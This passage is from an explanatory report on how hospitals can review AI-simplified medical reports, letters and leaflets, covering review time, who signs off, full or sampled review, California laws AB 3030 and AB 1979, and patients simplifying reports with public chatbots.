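Spending 28 hours of a specialist's time to stop one error is hard to justify for most scan reports, and two-thirds of the errors would still get through. Spending half an hour to stop one is easy to justify. The table also shows that an inattentive review takes as much time as a good one, so a hospital should improve its reviewers' attention before adding more reviewers.

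*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but frequent edits to scheduling details took the most time in total. Ordinary software can copy appointment dates and phone numbers from the record, which would save some review time and leave experts to check the medical content.

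Slow review can also push patients towards a version of the text that nobody has checked. The delay of three to four days in the trial that Naidu and colleagues describe is long enough for them to paste the original into a chatbot.

### Who should sign

The author of the source text knows what it means, but another reviewer can't always tell from the text alone. For example, "Stop drug X if haemoglobin is below 100 g/L" could be an instruction to the patient or to the family doctor. But authors are short of time. Alabed and colleagues cite the Royal College of Radiologists' view that radiology departments can't deal with large volumes of questions from patients. They also say radiologists might leave findings out of reports to avoid such questions. Having to sign the plain version as well might make this more likely.

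The treating clinician knows the patient, so they can see that a harmless-looking cyst matters because of an earlier cancer, or that the patient can't get to a blood test in two weeks. But a family doctor may not be able to judge whether a paraphrase of an MRI finding is accurate.

A central team can learn the scoring guide, work at a steady pace and notice when the same error recurs. But it doesn't know the patient and has to send unclear passages back to the author.

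Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements directly. A sensible division is for a central team to confirm in writing that the simplified text matches the source, with the author answering its questions. If a letter contains instructions, the treating clinician should also confirm in writing that it is right for the patient. Leaflets aren't written for an individual patient, so a specialist in the disease can take the clinician's role.

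A doctor's signature on a text also makes that doctor responsible for its errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, holds that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), a physician, cites this position and questions whether doctors can still meet that expectation when they so often miss AI errors. If a hospital gives a radiologist 30 seconds per text, the signature will do little to prevent errors, even though it makes the radiologist responsible for them.

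### Full, sampled or no review

Full review is the right default for discharge letters, cancer reports and any text with a dose or an instruction, because errors in these are more common or more harmful. It also makes sense for any new model, prompt, language or type of document until the hospital has measured its own error rates.

Leaflets also deserve full review, because thousands of people may read the same one. A single error would reach all of them, and an hour of checking amounts to only a few seconds per reader.

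In sampled review, experts read only the texts that the LLM judge flags and a random sample of the rest. A hospital can justify this for short, routine documents, such as X-ray reports on minor injuries, if an earlier period of full review found very few serious errors and the judge has passed a test on that kind of text. The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it return to full review.

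Sending texts without review is defensible for appointment reminders and notices that a result has arrived, but much harder to defend for a text that explains a diagnosis. Patients are likely to trust a text more when it comes from their hospital, and clinicians in the radiology studies were less willing to release simplified reports than to call them accurate. Supporters can fairly argue that many patients will use a public chatbot anyway, and that the hospital's own prompt would probably serve them better. If a hospital offers an unreviewed version on request, it should label the text as unreviewed on the screen where it appears.

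### What the law requires

The most specific rule found here is California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025. Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a human. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists this requirement as existing law. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains that the rule exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

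The exemption requires review by a licensed clinician but sets no standard for the quality of that review. The physicians in Biro's simulation were licensed and had the drafts in front of them, so in practice the faulty replies they approved could have gone out without a disclaimer. A hospital would do better to keep the disclaimer on every AI-drafted text. Under the exemption, a nurse or pharmacist on a central team could sign off on a text, but a science writer could not.

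A second California law, AB 1979, passed on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the vendor Paubox (2026). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which bars health facilities and practices from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care.

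The July version allows AI to handle communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders and notices of updates to a record. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" seems to fall within this allowance. Choosing which findings to leave out, or adding that a cyst is nothing to worry about, looks more like professional judgement. Until regulators or courts settle whether simplification requires professional judgement, a California hospital that sends simplified diagnoses without review takes both a legal and a clinical risk.

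The governor vetoed a related bill, AB 2575. It dealt with protecting clinicians who override AI decision tools and with responsibility when they don't, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a physician's blog post.

Elsewhere, whether a tool counts as a medical device may depend on its purpose. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review by UK researchers, conclude that an LLM for patients probably does if it is meant to inform diagnosis, monitoring or treatment decisions. One that gives general health information may fall outside device law, though data protection and consumer law still apply. A tool that only rewords a report is close to counting as a device, and adding advice brings it closer.

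### When a patient simplifies a report alone

None of these steps applies to a patient who pastes a report into a public chatbot. In *Authors’ Reply*, Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026) respond to Dave's criticism of their study of German online health texts. They accept that patients' own use and an institution's use are separate workflows, and say they will specify which one they are studying in future. They deny having confused the two, since their study took the layperson's point of view and discussed institutions separately.

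They also disagree about the evidence of errors. Three reviewers looked for false or out-of-context statements and agreed only 54.6% of the time (kappa 0.264). Dave argues that this figure doesn't show whether the texts were unclear or the reviewers differed in knowledge or strictness. Miftaroski and colleagues answer that the accuracy check was never meant to be systematic, and that anyone can compare the errors they describe, such as a statement about myocarditis taken out of context, with the original texts. Both are right, because one confirmed distortion proves that such errors happen, whatever the kappa, but patients also need to know how often they happen, which this study can't establish.

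Miftaroski and colleagues agree with Dave about readability scores and support testing readers directly. Dave proposes testing whether patients notice errors, what they intend to do after reading, and whether they trust the text too much or too little. Neither Dave nor Miftaroski and colleagues offer a safeguard for someone who already has the report at home.

The law offers little protection here. California's disclaimer rule applies to health care providers, not patients. AB 1979 brings businesses that offer health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, which protects patients' data but doesn't require accurate answers. AB 1979 covers only chatbots marketed as supporting health services, so it may not cover general-purpose ones.

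Quickly giving patients a reviewed plain-language version of their report is probably the best protection a hospital can offer. If the hospital can't review every report in time, it can publish explanations of common findings, which experts need to review only once, and link to them beside each result.

Patients who use a chatbot anyway can ask it, in a new conversation, to compare the simplified text with the original and quote the passage behind each claim. Because models are worse at detecting omissions, patients should also check that every date, dose, number and "if" in the original appears in the simplified text. This takes no medical training, and with the drug X letter it would show that "two weeks" and "below 100" are missing. If the chatbot offers reassurance that isn't in the original, the patient should call the clinic before relying on it.
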